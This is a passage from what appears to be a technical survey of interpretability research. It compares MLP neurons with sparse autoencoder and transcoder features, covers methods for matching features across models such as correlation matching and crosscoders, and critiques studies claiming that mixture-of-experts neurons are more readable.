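The number of neuron features also depends on the encoder's starting weights. When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized the encoder rows to the neurons' input directions, the share of features with an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11% to 92%, with similar reconstruction. Many different encoders evidently satisfy the training objective, so an encoder direction that matches no neuron may reflect the starting weights more than the model.

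### What learned features still do better

The difference between neurons and learned features is clearest for specific phrases. In the earlier test with 1,500 word pairs, 75.6% of the transcoder features chosen for Gemma 3 4B had their word pair in the passage that activated the feature most strongly, compared with almost none of the neurons. Neurons in mixture-of-experts models do somewhat better.

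This advantage depends heavily on the transcoder. For Qwen 3 4B, a transcoder with Matryoshka training matched 21.7% of the pairs, compared with 2.6% for an ordinary TopK transcoder and 0.6% for the neurons. Both transcoders were about equally good at distinguishing texts with the phrase from texts without it, so a probing score would not have shown which one had units for the phrases.

Neurons detected broader concepts better than learned features did. Shabalin and Piotrowski ran 113 probing tasks, covering subjects such as sentiment, code and factual recall, on nine pairs of a model and a learned dictionary. In all nine, the best single neuron outperformed the best learned feature on average. In Gemma 3 4B, neurons did better on 70 tasks, the transcoder did better on 18, and 25 were ties. The tests used the neurons' full activations, including weak ones, so the result is evidence that neurons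 can detect a known concept, but it is little evidence of whether people can interpret them.

Learned features may also help in early layers. When Shabalin and Piotrowski traced predictions through nine transcoders, neuron features made up at most a third of the units in the first third of the layers. In the last third, they usually made up between 40% and 75%. Early neurons may be more polysemantic, which would make a transcoder less likely to copy them. However, the seed experiments covered only layer 22, so it is unknown how many of these early features would reappear in a second run.

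In the sort evals described earlier, labels for learned features also remained more accurate at weaker activations than labels for neurons did. Learned features are therefore a better choice for an analyst who needs a label to apply whenever a unit is active, not only when it is strongly active.

The earlier example of translating the Russian word for "red" shows what a transcoder can add to a set of polysemantic neurons. Unlike the three neurons involved, a TopK transcoder had several features whose strongest passages all contained "red". Shabalin and Piotrowski approximated the output direction of one of them as a mixture of four neurons:

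$$d \approx 0.68\,n_{5039} + 0.38\,n_{7405} + 0.15\,n_{10100} + 0.09\,n_{4137}$$

The first two neurons are the red-or-transparent neuron and the colour neuron. The last two respond to the letter R and to similar-sounding word pieces such as "rid" and "rip". The mixture has a similarity of 0.85 to the feature, compared with 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone. The transcoder combined several ambiguous neurons into one clear feature, which is what learned features are meant to do.

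This result comes from a single prompt, and a Gemma Scope transcoder produced a different result. Its main features for the prompt were copies of the same three neurons, including one that also mixed red with transparent. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model really represents the cleaner features.

### Why the comparisons disagree

The biggest difference between the older and newer work is the treatment of weak activations. Bricken and colleagues deliberately included them, and the median neuron scored 0. Ye and colleagues discarded all but ten activations per token, and neurons scored nearly as well as SAE features. These findings are compatible because a neuron can have a clear meaning when it is strongly active and no discernible meaning when it is weakly active. Discarding weak activations removes the unclear part, but also some of what the neuron does. An SAE's sparsity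 penalty or TopK step applies a similar filter during training, so comparing its features with raw neurons partly measures the effect of that filter.

It also matters where in the model the neurons and features come from. The Claude 3 Sonnet comparison was between features from the residual stream and MLP neurons. Arora and colleagues pointed out that several earlier circuit studies used coordinates of the MLP output instead of true neurons. Neither design compares a layer's true neurons with features learned from the same layer.

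Baselines changed as well. A score of 0.78 is less impressive when a random model scores 0.68, and the frozen SAEs described earlier show that parts of a learned dictionary can be random without much loss on several measures. Judging each method by its gain over chance leaves less room for a large gap.

Differences between the models may explain some of the rest. A one-layer model with 512 neurons has to represent everything it has learned with far fewer neurons than Gemma-2-2B, which has 9,216 in every layer, so its neurons may well be more polysemantic. No one has run the 2023 protocol, with its blinded annotator and full range of activations, on thresholded neurons in a current model, and Shabalin and Piotrowski used no human raters. It is therefore still unknown how readable a modern neuron is to a person across its full range of activations.

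### Choosing a unit

Neurons are the sensible default for MLP layers in the later half of a model, because they cost nothing to obtain and are certain to be part of the computation. Learned features are worth their cost for particular jobs:

| Job | Unit to try first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a prediction in later layers | Neurons, split by sign, top 64 or so | No reconstruction error; small circuits |
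| Detect a known, broad concept | Neurons with full activations | Better than transcoders on most probing tasks |
| Find a specific phrase or rare topic | Wide transcoder | Neurons are too few |
| Study early layers | Transcoder, trained with several seeds | Few features there match a neuron |
| Separate a neuron's meanings | Transcoder, or clusters of the neuron's activations | Can combine neurons into a clearer unit |
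| Find concepts that several layers build up | SAE on the residual stream | No single MLP layer contains the whole concept |

For studying an MLP, a transcoder is usually a better choice than an SAE trained on the MLP's output. In the model whose true neurons were known, Korznikov and colleagues found that the transcoder's output directions were closer to the correct ones than the SAE's were. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise giving a transcoder at least four times as many features as the layer has neurons, since a narrower one may use most of its capacity on imperfect copies of the neurons. The Gemma transcoder that Ye and colleagues tested had less than twice as many features as the layer had neurons.

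An analyst who already has a transcoder can compare each important feature with the neurons using two matrix multiplications, one for the encoder rows and one for the decoder columns. If a feature matches a neuron in both comparisons, the analyst can use the neuron instead, with a threshold to remove its weaker activations. If a feature matches no neuron, the analyst needs more evidence before treating it as part of the model. The feature should reappear when the transcoder is trained with another seed, and ablating it should change the output as its label predicts.

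## Comparing features between two different models

Most comparisons so far have been between different kinds of units in one model. With two models, an analyst may want to know whether a feature of one also exists in the other, or whether one model's features are easier to read. These are separate questions, because two models could represent the same concepts while one spreads each concept over many more neurons.

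### Matching units by when they fire

Features in two different models can't be matched by comparing weights, as *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) explains. The order of the units is arbitrary, so neuron 17 in one model doesn't correspond to neuron 17 in another. The axes of the residual stream are arbitrary too, so two models can store the same feature in unrelated directions. The vectors can also have different numbers of dimensions, such as 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B and 3,584 in Gemma-2-9B. Maximum-cosine matching, which works for SAEs trained on the same activations, therefore fails across models.

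Instead, the analyst runs both models on the same text and computes the Pearson correlation between each unit $i$ in one model and each unit $j$ in the other:

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(a_i - \mu_i)(b_j - \mu_j)\big]}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the two units' activations, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are their means and standard deviations over all tokens. A unit's match is the unit in the other model with the highest correlation. Suppose a unit has activations of 0, 2, 0 and 4 on four tokens. A unit with 0, 1, 0 and 2 has a correlation of 1 with it, because multiplying activations by a positive constant doesn't change the correlation. A unit with 0, 4, 0 and 2 fires on the same tokens, but its correlation with the first is only 0.64.

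Feature splitting also lowers the similarity. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the correlation that doesn't subtract the means. If one feature corresponds to four equally strong features in another dictionary, each firing on a different quarter of the cases, its similarity to each is $\sqrt{1/4}$, or 0.5. With a threshold of 0.7, an analyst would wrongly conclude that the feature is missing. Suvorikova and colleagues therefore calculate how each feature's activation is divided among all its counterparts.

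The number of matches also depends on how the analyst counts them. If ten features in one model share the same best match in the other, a one-way count gives ten matches. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) uses mutual nearest neighbours, pairs in which each feature is the other's best match, so the same ten features give at most one match.

A high correlation shows that two features respond to the same text, but the models may still use them differently. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that even within one model, two SAE features can always fire together but write in perpendicular directions, or never fire together but write in the same direction.

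### Recurring neurons and features

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed. This is a favourable case for finding matches, because the models shared the same training data. They used 100 million tokens to look for each neuron's best match in four other models.

The highest of many thousands of correlations can be large by chance, so Gurnee and colleagues ran the same search on a baseline, made by randomly mixing the neurons in each layer of the other model. They counted a neuron as universal if its best real correlation exceeded its best baseline correlation by more than 0.5 on average. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium passed, as did 4.16% of those in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. The universal neurons fired less often than others and usually had clear meanings.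 The researchers acknowledge that the 0.5 threshold is arbitrary, but the low numbers suggest that most individual neurons do not recur even under these conditions.

Lan and colleagues tested whether SAE features that match are also arranged similarly in the two models. They paired features by correlation, then removed duplicates, pairs that fired mainly on punctuation or spaces, and pairs whose most strongly activating tokens had no word in common. They used SVCCA to compare the decoder directions of the remaining pairs, usually about 20% of the original set. SVCCA finds the directions in each space that correlate best and is unaffected by rotation.

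For middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, Lan and colleagues found an SVCCA score of 0.70, compared with 0.009 when they paired the features at random. A second measure, based on the distances between features, gave a much lower similarity of 0.195. For late layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B, only 7% of the pairs remained and the SVCCA score was 0.3. The comparison with random pairings shows that correct matching matters, but it doesn't account for the features that Lan and colleagues discarded. The result is therefore good evidence that some features are arranged similarly in both models, but not that whole dictionaries are.

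### Transformers and Mamba

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared the transformer Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M. Mamba has no attention. It compresses the earlier text into a state of fixed size, which it updates at every token. Both models use the same tokenizer and learned from the same dataset. Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 features on every layer and matched the features over 1 million tokens. To separate the effect of the architecture from ordinary variation, they repeated the search with smaller changes:

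| Pythia features compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Another SAE run on the same model | 0.81 |
| Another Pythia with a different seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

Changing the architecture therefore lowered the average by only 0.02 more than changing the seed did. Matching features also appeared at similar relative depths. Pythia's neurons and Mamba's internal activations showed almost no similarity when compared directly.

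The small difference may slightly understate the effect of the architecture. Mamba has twice as many layers, so each Pythia feature had about 590,000 possible matches in Mamba, compared with 295,000 in the other Pythia, which made a close match in Mamba more likely. The features with correlations near 1 were mostly simple ones that fired on a single token, while more complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Heap and colleagues found that SAEs can learn single-token features even from transformers with random weights, so some of the similarity may come from the text rather than from what the models learned.

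A low threshold for counting features as aligned can make two models look far more similar than they are. In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Joshi and colleagues (2026) report that 99.98% of Mamba-130M's features align with features in Pythia-70M. They counted features as aligned if their Jaccard overlap was above 0.35. This overlap is the number of tokens on which both features fire divided by the number on which at least one does. The best overlaps ranged from only 0.23 to 0.41. If two features fire equally often, an overlap of 0.35 means they share about half of their active tokens.

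The 99.98% figure is not good evidence that the models share nearly all their features. Nagaraj and colleagues chose their threshold after seeing the data and had no random baseline. Two unrelated features that each fire on half of all tokens would have an overlap of 0.33 by chance. The dictionaries also differed in size, with 12,288 features for Mamba and 32,768 for Pythia.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder avoids matching two separate dictionaries by training one dictionary on both models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. For activations $x^A$ and $x^B$ on the same text, it computes

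$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^A_{\text{enc}}x^A + W^B_{\text{enc}}x^B + b\big), \qquad \hat{x}^m = W^m_{\text{dec}}f + b^m$$

and minimises

$$\sum_{m \in \{A,B\}} \lVert x^m - \hat{x}^m \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\big(\lVert d^A_i \rVert + \lVert d^B_i \rVert\big)$$

Each feature has one activation but two decoder directions, $d^A_i$ for model A and $d^B_i$ for model B. If one direction has a length near zero, the feature appears to be exclusive to the other model. Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with the base model it was fine-tuned from, using a dictionary of 1 million features. They found 4,000 to 5,000 exclusive features for each model, most of which were not immediately interpretable.

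A feature can look exclusive to one model because the penalty shrinks decoder lengths just as it shrinks activations in an SAE. Suppose a feature has a strength of 1 in the fine-tuned model and 0.08 in the base model. If its activation is 1 and $\lambda = 0.2$, the best decoder lengths are 0.9 and 0, so the feature wrongly appears to be new. The penalty also allows a shared feature to split into two units, one for each model, which can hide that it is shared. If both units fire together, their total penalty is the same as for one shared unit.

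Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, tested for both errors in Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. For each feature that appeared exclusive to the chat model, they measured how well its chat direction could explain the base model's activations. Most of the 3,176 such features from the crosscoder with an L1 penalty failed this test. BatchTopK largely solved the problem, because it doesn't penalise decoder length directly and its limit on active units favours one shared unit over two separate ones. But over full responses, the parts of the activations that either crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference in the models' behaviour as the parts it captured.

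Crosscoders can also favour shared features. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that a shared feature reduces the error in two models, while an exclusive feature reduces it in only one. When the dictionary is too small for every feature, an exclusive feature has to cover more cases to be worth including. In their comparisons, exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones and tended to be more polysemantic. An analyst could easily mistake this for evidence that features exclusive to one model are harder to interpret.

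### Comparing different model families

Jiralerspong and Bricken extended the method to models with different architectures and tokenizers in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026). They aligned the texts by expanding the token windows until both decoded to the same words. They also reserved some units for each model, so that these units could not affect the other model's reconstruction.

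In artificial data with known features, a crosscoder with units reserved for each model recovered more of the exclusive features than a standard crosscoder, but usually with more false positives. Comparing Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B, it found a Qwen feature that controlled agreement with Chinese Communist Party positions and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. The reserved units are exclusive by design, whether or not the underlying concepts are, so their features need a separate check. Each feature was translated into the other model with a separately trained linear map, and its effects on the two models' responses were compared. Features from the reserved units scored as more exclusive than the most one-sided features of the standard crosscoder.

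*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compared a small dense model with a small mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP parameters on each token. Both were trained on the same 1 billion tokens. The paper's crosscoder found 18,940 shared features, 3,226 exclusive to the dense model and 910 exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model.

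These counts depend on the assumption that a shared feature has the same direction in both models. A standard crosscoder had classed many features as shared even though their directions in the two models had a similarity near zero. Chaudhari and colleagues took this as a sign of false matches and forced a set of features to have the same direction in both models. But separately trained models can have unrelated axes, so even a truly shared feature could have a similarity near zero. Chaudhari and colleagues also conclude that the mixture-of-experts model has more specialised features, but its exclusive features fired more often than the shared ones, and they had not yet checked what the features meant.

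Newer methods aim to make one dictionary reusable across several models. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson et al., 2026) trained one on four models of about 1 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four share the same numbered features. During training, a single model sometimes determines which features are active, so that the dictionary also works with that model alone. The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for separate SAEs and 57.4% for a crosscoder. Correlations between the models' activations were 1.8 times as high as for separate SAEs matched after training.

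Higher correlations are partly expected because the training objective rewards using the same features across models. The labels are a more independent test. Scores for how clearly a label described a feature correlated strongly between models, at 0.93, but scores for whether the feature had the effect its label implied correlated at only 0.37. Only 10.6% of the pairs of a shared label and a model reached the clarity threshold, compared with 4.1% to 10.2% for the separate SAEs.

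*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) first translates the activations of several models into a common space and then trains one SAE there. On the same text, the 32 strongest features in two models had a Jaccard overlap of about 0.6, so about 24 of the 32 were the same. The overlap was similar for OLMo, which was not used to train the SAE. This makes it less likely that the SAE memorised how to match its training models.

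### What a fair comparison of readability needs

Even a perfect set of matches would not show which model is easier to read. For that, the analyst needs to score both models with the same passages, judge and thresholds, and compare each score with that of a randomly initialised copy of the same model. If the units come from SAEs, the SAEs also need the same training budget and similar L0. Several properties of the models can still distort the result:

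| Match or report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Training data | A model trained on simpler text has simpler concepts to represent |
| Loss | A worse model may be easier to read because it has learned less |
| Active and total parameters | One affects the computation per token, the other the capacity to store information |
| Width | With more neurons, each may have fewer features to represent |
| Number of units searched | The best of a larger group tends to score higher |
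| Share of units alive | An average over live units hides how many are unused |
| Share of computation in readable units | A model can have many readable units that do very little |

It isn't always possible to match two models on everything. A mixture-of-experts model with 10 billion parameters might use only 2 billion on each token, so no single dense model can match both numbers. *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (2026) therefore compares each mixture-of-experts model with dense models close to its active size and others close to its total size, where the same model family has them. If a result holds in both comparisons, parameter count is less likely to explain it.

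Which of two models seems more readable can depend on whether dead neurons are counted. Suppose each model has 10,000 neurons. In the first, all are alive and 30% are readable. In the second, only 20% are alive, but 60% of those are readable. The second model has a higher percentage of readable neurons among its live ones, but only 1,200 readable neurons in total, compared with 3,000 in the first. Those 1,200 might still account for more of their model's behavior than the 3,000 do of theirs, which the analyst can check by measuring each set's faithfulness as a circuit.

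### How searching more units raises the best score

Suppose an analyst looks for the neuron that best detects a concept, using 100 passages, half of which contain it. None of the neurons has anything to do with the concept, so each has a true accuracy of 0.5. By chance, individual scores vary around this value with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the neurons' errors are independent, the best one will typically score:

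| Neurons searched | Best score on the first 100 passages | Same neuron on 100 new passages |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| 100,000 | 0.72 | 0.50 |

The larger model appears to have a better detector only because the search had more chances to find a high score by chance. Choosing the neuron on one set of passages and scoring it on another removes this advantage. The two sets should come from different documents, since passages from the same document can share accidental patterns. Suvorikova and colleagues also select features on separate data and evaluate them on held-out documents.

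Testing on new passages doesn't remove the larger model's advantage of having more neurons to choose from if those neurons differ in true accuracy. Suppose true accuracies vary around 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the measurement noise has the same standard deviation. The neurons chosen from the smaller and larger models would then score about 0.71 and 0.76 on new passages. In this case the larger model does have a better detector, but its typical neuron is no more readable. To compare typical neurons, the analyst should score equal-sized random samples from both models. To compare the best neurons fairly, the analyst can repeatedly draw 1,000 neurons from the larger model and search only those.

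### Comparing readability at several levels of skill

When two models differ in loss, a single readability score can't separate a better design from a weaker model. A capability-interpretability frontier deals with this by comparing several models of each design. The analyst varies their size or sparsity, then plots how well they predict text against how readable they are. For example, two designs might need circuits of these sizes for the same set of tasks:

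| Loss (lower is better) | Units in a circuit, design A | Units in a circuit, design B |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 200 | 100 |
| 3.0 | 400 | 250 |
| 2.8 | 900 | 1,000 |

Among the weaker models, those with design B are easier to read, but this advantage disappears at the lowest loss. Someone who compared the two designs only at a loss of 3.2 would wrongly conclude that B is always better.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* compares sparse models, whose weights are mostly zero, with dense models at similar loss. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller. Changing the number of nonzero weights made the models either more readable but less capable, or the reverse, while making them wider could improve both. The comparison therefore has to vary width for both designs, or an improvement that comes from a wider model may seem to come from sparsity.

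## Mixture-of-experts models against dense models

Engineers build mixture-of-experts (MoE) models to save computation, but the design might also make neurons easier to read. An MoE layer replaces one large MLP with $N$ smaller ones, the experts. At each token, a router multiplies the residual stream by a matrix to get one score per expert, turns the scores into weights $g_i$ with a softmax, and runs only the $A$ experts with the highest scores. The layer's output is their weighted sum:

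$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top } A} g_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

Each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts with 768 neurons each, for a total of 98,304 neurons. The model runs 8 of these experts on each token, so each token uses 6,144 neurons per layer. The dense model Qwen3-4B has 9,728 neurons per layer and computes all of them on every token.

### How routing could reduce superposition

The larger number of neurons in an MoE model is one reason to expect less superposition. In a dense layer, a neuron that represents only chess openings uses computation on every token, so it is more efficient for it to represent other features as well. In an MoE layer, the same neuron uses no computation on tokens that the router sends to other experts.

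Routing also limits interference, because a feature can interfere only with others in the same expert. If the router sends chess tokens to one expert and genetics tokens to another, the chess and genetics features cannot interfere with each other in that layer, however similar their directions are.

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue in *RouterInterp* that the same reasoning can also favour experts that mix unrelated topics. Features that rarely occur together interfere little, so a router can put chess and genetics in the same expert. Training also encourages mixing, because it usually includes a penalty for uneven use of the experts. If a training batch contains only a few topics, the router has to spread each topic over many experts to avoid the penalty.

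Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested the idea on toy models that, like those of Elhage and colleagues, compress and reconstruct artificial features. They gave a dense model 20 dimensions for 100 features, then divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense model stored the most features per dimension, and this figure fell as the number of experts grew. But the dense model also had the lowest loss at every level of feature sparsity, though its lead shrank with more experts. The MoE models had less superposition partly because they stored fewer features.

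The measure itself leaves some doubt about the larger models. For experts with $m$ dimensions and weight matrices $W^e$, it is

$$\frac1A \sum_{e=1}^{N} p_e\, \frac{\lVert W^e \rVert_F^2}{m}$$

where $\lVert W^e \rVert_F^2$, the sum of the squared weights, approximates the number of features in expert $e$. The paper describes $p_e$ both as the probability that the model uses the expert and as the expert's average weight. The probabilities add up to $A$, so dividing by $A$ gives a proper average. The weights add up to one, in which case the result would be too low by a factor of $A$. This factor is 1 for the model with 4 experts, but 2 and 5 for those with 10 and 20.

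Chaudhari and colleagues also looked for the phase changes seen in dense toy models, where a small change in a feature's importance or rarity can abruptly switch it from being ignored to having its own dimension or sharing one. They varied both properties in tiny models with two or three features and one active expert. Models with one expert in total showed the expected sharp boundaries. With two or three experts, the transitions were more gradual, and one expert usually gave the most important feature a cleaner representation. These MoE models had more total parameters than the dense ones because the experiment matched only active parameters.

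These results do not show that the neurons in an expert are readable. Chaudhari and colleagues use "monosemantic" to mean that features overlap little, but features at right angles can still each involve several neurons, as the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) do in the earlier example. Also, among 1,000 experts from models with ordinary random initialization, 461 stored no feature free of superposition.

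### Probing the neurons inside experts

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) looked for the same effect in six MoE and six dense language models. They used 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 elements of LaTeX (a typesetting language), 20 elements of program code and 10 properties of the token's text, such as whether it contains a digit.

For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them positive examples. They ran sparse probing in every layer of a dense model and every expert of an MoE model, with classifiers that used $k$ = 1 to 64 neurons. They trained on 75% of the tokens and tested on the rest. Each concept's score was the F1 of the best layer in the dense model or the best expert in any layer of the MoE model.

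The MoE models scored higher than dense models with a similar number of active parameters in all four groups of concepts. The gap was largest at $k=1$, where a single neuron in an expert often reached a nearly perfect score. Dense models needed more neurons to reach similar scores.

Herbst and colleagues tested whether total size explained the mixture-of-experts models' lead by comparing OLMoE-1B-7B, which has 7 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion per token, with the dense OLMo-7B, which uses all 7 billion. OLMoE scored clearly higher. Scores also rose as routing became sparser. Mixtral-8x7B, which activates a quarter of its experts, scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates about 6%. The researchers concluded that sparse routing, more than size, makes neurons less polysemantic.

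### The choice of the best expert

That conclusion depends on how the best expert was found. The paper describes a training set and a test set but no third set for choosing among experts, and the scores it reports come from the test set. The search therefore seems to have used the same data as the final score, which favours models with more candidates. Multiplying layers by experts gives the number of classifiers competing for each concept and each value of $k$:

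| Model | Share of experts active | Classifiers compared | Neurons in the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | Dense | 32 | 0.35 million |
| Qwen3-4B | Dense | 36 | 0.35 million |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 25% | 256 | 3.7 million |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 12.5% | 1,024 | 1.0 million |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.25% | 6,144 | 4.7 million |

The models with sparser routing also had more classifiers to choose from, so either the routing or the number of classifiers could explain the trend from Mixtral to Qwen3. The number of neurons is a less likely explanation, because Mixtral has more than three times as many neurons as OLMoE. In the OLMo comparison, the two models have similar total parameters, but OLMoE had 32 times as many classifiers and three times as many neurons as the dense model.

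Experts also had smaller test sets, because each classifier used only the tokens that the router sent to its expert. With even routing, an expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B would receive about 312 of the 5,000 tokens, leaving 78 for testing. If the classifiers for all 6,144 experts had a true accuracy of 90% and made independent errors, one or two would get all 78 right by luck. Under the same assumptions, the best layer of a dense model with 36 layers and 1,250 test tokens would reach only about 92%.

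Routing also changes the proportion of positive examples each expert receives, which can inflate F1. A classifier that labels every token positive has an F1 of $2p/(1+p)$, where $p$ is the share of positive tokens. On the balanced data used for a dense model, this is 0.67. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert are positive, it is 0.95, even if the expert's neurons carry no information about the concept. Choosing the expert with the highest F1 therefore favours experts that receive mostly positive tokens, and the paper describes no step that restores the balance.

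Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router acts as a first filter, and they wanted to measure how experts represent concepts on the tokens they process. That is a reasonable question, but their answer attributes the router's filtering to the neurons. Their controls were matching by active parameters and the OLMo comparison. They did not match the number of candidates, the training data or the loss, and they reported no results for randomly initialised models.

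The lead at $k=1$ may still be real, because it appeared across many concepts and several model families. To measure its size, researchers would need to balance the classes within each expert and correct for the larger search. Even then, a neuron that detects nouns among an expert's tokens could also respond to something else.

### Labelling a whole expert

Herbst and colleagues also treated each expert as one unit and asked a language model to label it. This needs a measure of when an expert is active. The router's weight is not enough, because an expert can receive a high weight and still write almost nothing. They used the length of the vector that the expert adds to the residual stream:

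$$g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x) \rVert_2$$

They ran 2 million tokens through each model and kept the 40 passages with the strongest contributions from each expert. Gemini 3 Flash wrote a label for each expert from 20 of these passages and the tokens that the expert promoted in them. It then judged 20 new examples, 10 from the expert's remaining strong passages and 10 from other experts in the layer. Most labels for OLMoE, ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B had an F1 above 0.8.

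Many of the experts' labels described narrow tasks. One expert in OLMoE's last layer closes brackets in LaTeX formulas, and another, one layer earlier, completes role-playing game vocabulary. An expert in Qwen3 responds to the administrative geography of Iran. Herbst and colleagues therefore describe experts as specialists in fine-grained tasks, not in broad subjects such as biology or in particular tokens.

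They supported this by grouping the vocabulary into 10 to 5,000 clusters and measuring how much the tokens an expert promotes differ from the layer's average. For the LaTeX expert, the score rose from 0.05 with 10 clusters to 0.35 with 5,000. They read such increases as a sign of narrow specialisation. But merging clusters can never increase the score, so using more clusters tends to raise the score of any expert whose promoted tokens differ from the average.

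To test the labels' effects, they chose 30 OLMoE experts and generated 20 prompts for each, in which the label implied that the expert should promote a certain word. In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that directly raised the word's score the most. This is a weak test because OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer and the others contribute nothing, so any active expert that raises the score at all is in the top eight. The control prompts, which were written for other experts, are more informative. In 80% of these cases, the router did not select the expert. Neither result shows how removing the expert would affect the output.

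Lasy and colleagues scored the same kind of label under stricter conditions. They drew examples from all the text that reached an expert, not just its strongest passages, and used 15 positive and 85 negative examples. The judge had to find a match in context instead of accepting a similar token. The labels scored 0.305 on OLMoE and 0.383 on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI.

These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because always answering "active" scores 0.67 on a balanced set but only 0.26 here. On OLMoE, the labels did little better than always answering "active", and 19% of them scored zero. An average OLMoE expert processes about 250,000 of 2 million tokens, so a label based on its 20 strongest passages can miss most of what it does.

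### What experts specialise in

Lasy and colleagues propose *RouterInterp*, a method that describes an expert as a list of features. It uses SAE features that predict when the router selects the expert, and shows a language model examples of each feature with and without the expert active. The resulting descriptions scored 0.602 on OLMoE and 0.492 on gpt-oss-20b. One expert handled herbs and spices as well as code directives in C and C++.

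To measure how varied an expert's features are, they took each expert's 20 most predictive features and grouped all the feature labels into about 50 clusters by meaning. In both models, an expert's features fell into about 11 clusters on average, compared with about 17 for random assignment. They expected a specialist in one subject to occupy a single cluster, but this is too strict, because a broad subject such as medicine could easily span several. The result still shows that experts are far from having one narrow topic, though their features are somewhat more related than a random selection.

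In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for specialisation among neurons regardless of which expert contained them. In six models, they ranked neurons by the size of their contribution to the layer's output on chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code, then compared the top 6.25% for each kind of text. Two samples of the same kind shared 58–74% of these neurons and samples of different kinds shared 15–24%, compared with about 6% expected for random sets.

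Zhou and colleagues found that neurons important for only one kind of text were concentrated in certain experts. For a given kind of text, these experts made up 13–23% of the total but contained 66–83% of the neurons exclusive to it. The router also sent them more of that text than of other kinds, by 4 to 26 percentage points. But the same experts also contained neurons important for other subjects. This explains how some researchers could find experts associated with a domain while others, including Mixtral's developers, found no obvious pattern by topic.

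These results show where the model processes a subject, not whether its neurons are monosemantic. A neuron could be important for all mathematics and still respond to many unrelated things within mathematics. The groups also partly reflect the format of the text, since groups from multiple-choice and free-form versions of similar material shared only 35% of their neurons on average.

The sequence of experts that a token passes through may be more specific than any one expert. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, recorded the highest-scoring expert for each token in each of nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b. Tokens that took the same path often had related meanings, such as "overseas" and two Chinese words for it. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, colons took different paths depending on whether they marked a type in Python code, introduced a list or separated hours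 from minutes.

A path is bound to be more selective than an expert, since nine layers with 32 experts each allow about 35 trillion paths. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey therefore also checked what kind of information determines the path. The router's scores depend on the residual stream through a single matrix, so the researchers could split the stream exactly into a part that affects the scores and a part that cannot. They clustered tokens by each part across the nine layers. For both parts, at least 95% of the clusters passed an automated check for interpretability. But ten token occurrences from one cluster included an average of 4.3 distinct tokens for the part that affects the scores, compared with 1.1 for the other part. The router thus seems to group words by meaning or function, even though individual experts remain polysemantic.

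### Neurons for specific phrases

The most direct sign that mixture-of-experts models have finer-grained neurons comes from the test with 1,500 word pairs described earlier. Shabalin and Piotrowski ran it on Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which activates 8 of 128 routed experts per token, plus one shared expert that is always active. For 20.1% of the pairs, the passage that most strongly activated the best routed neuron contained the phrase. This rate is well above that of neurons in the dense Gemma 3 4B, which almost never passed the test, but well below that of Gemma 3 4B's transcoder.

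A lucky choice of neuron can't easily explain this result, because very few passages contain any given phrase. But each layer of Gemma 4 has about nine times as many neurons as a layer of Gemma 3 4B, the whole model is larger and newer, and the test included no dense model of similar total size. The test therefore shows that an MoE model can have some neurons for specific phrases, but it doesn't show that routing made its typical neuron clearer.

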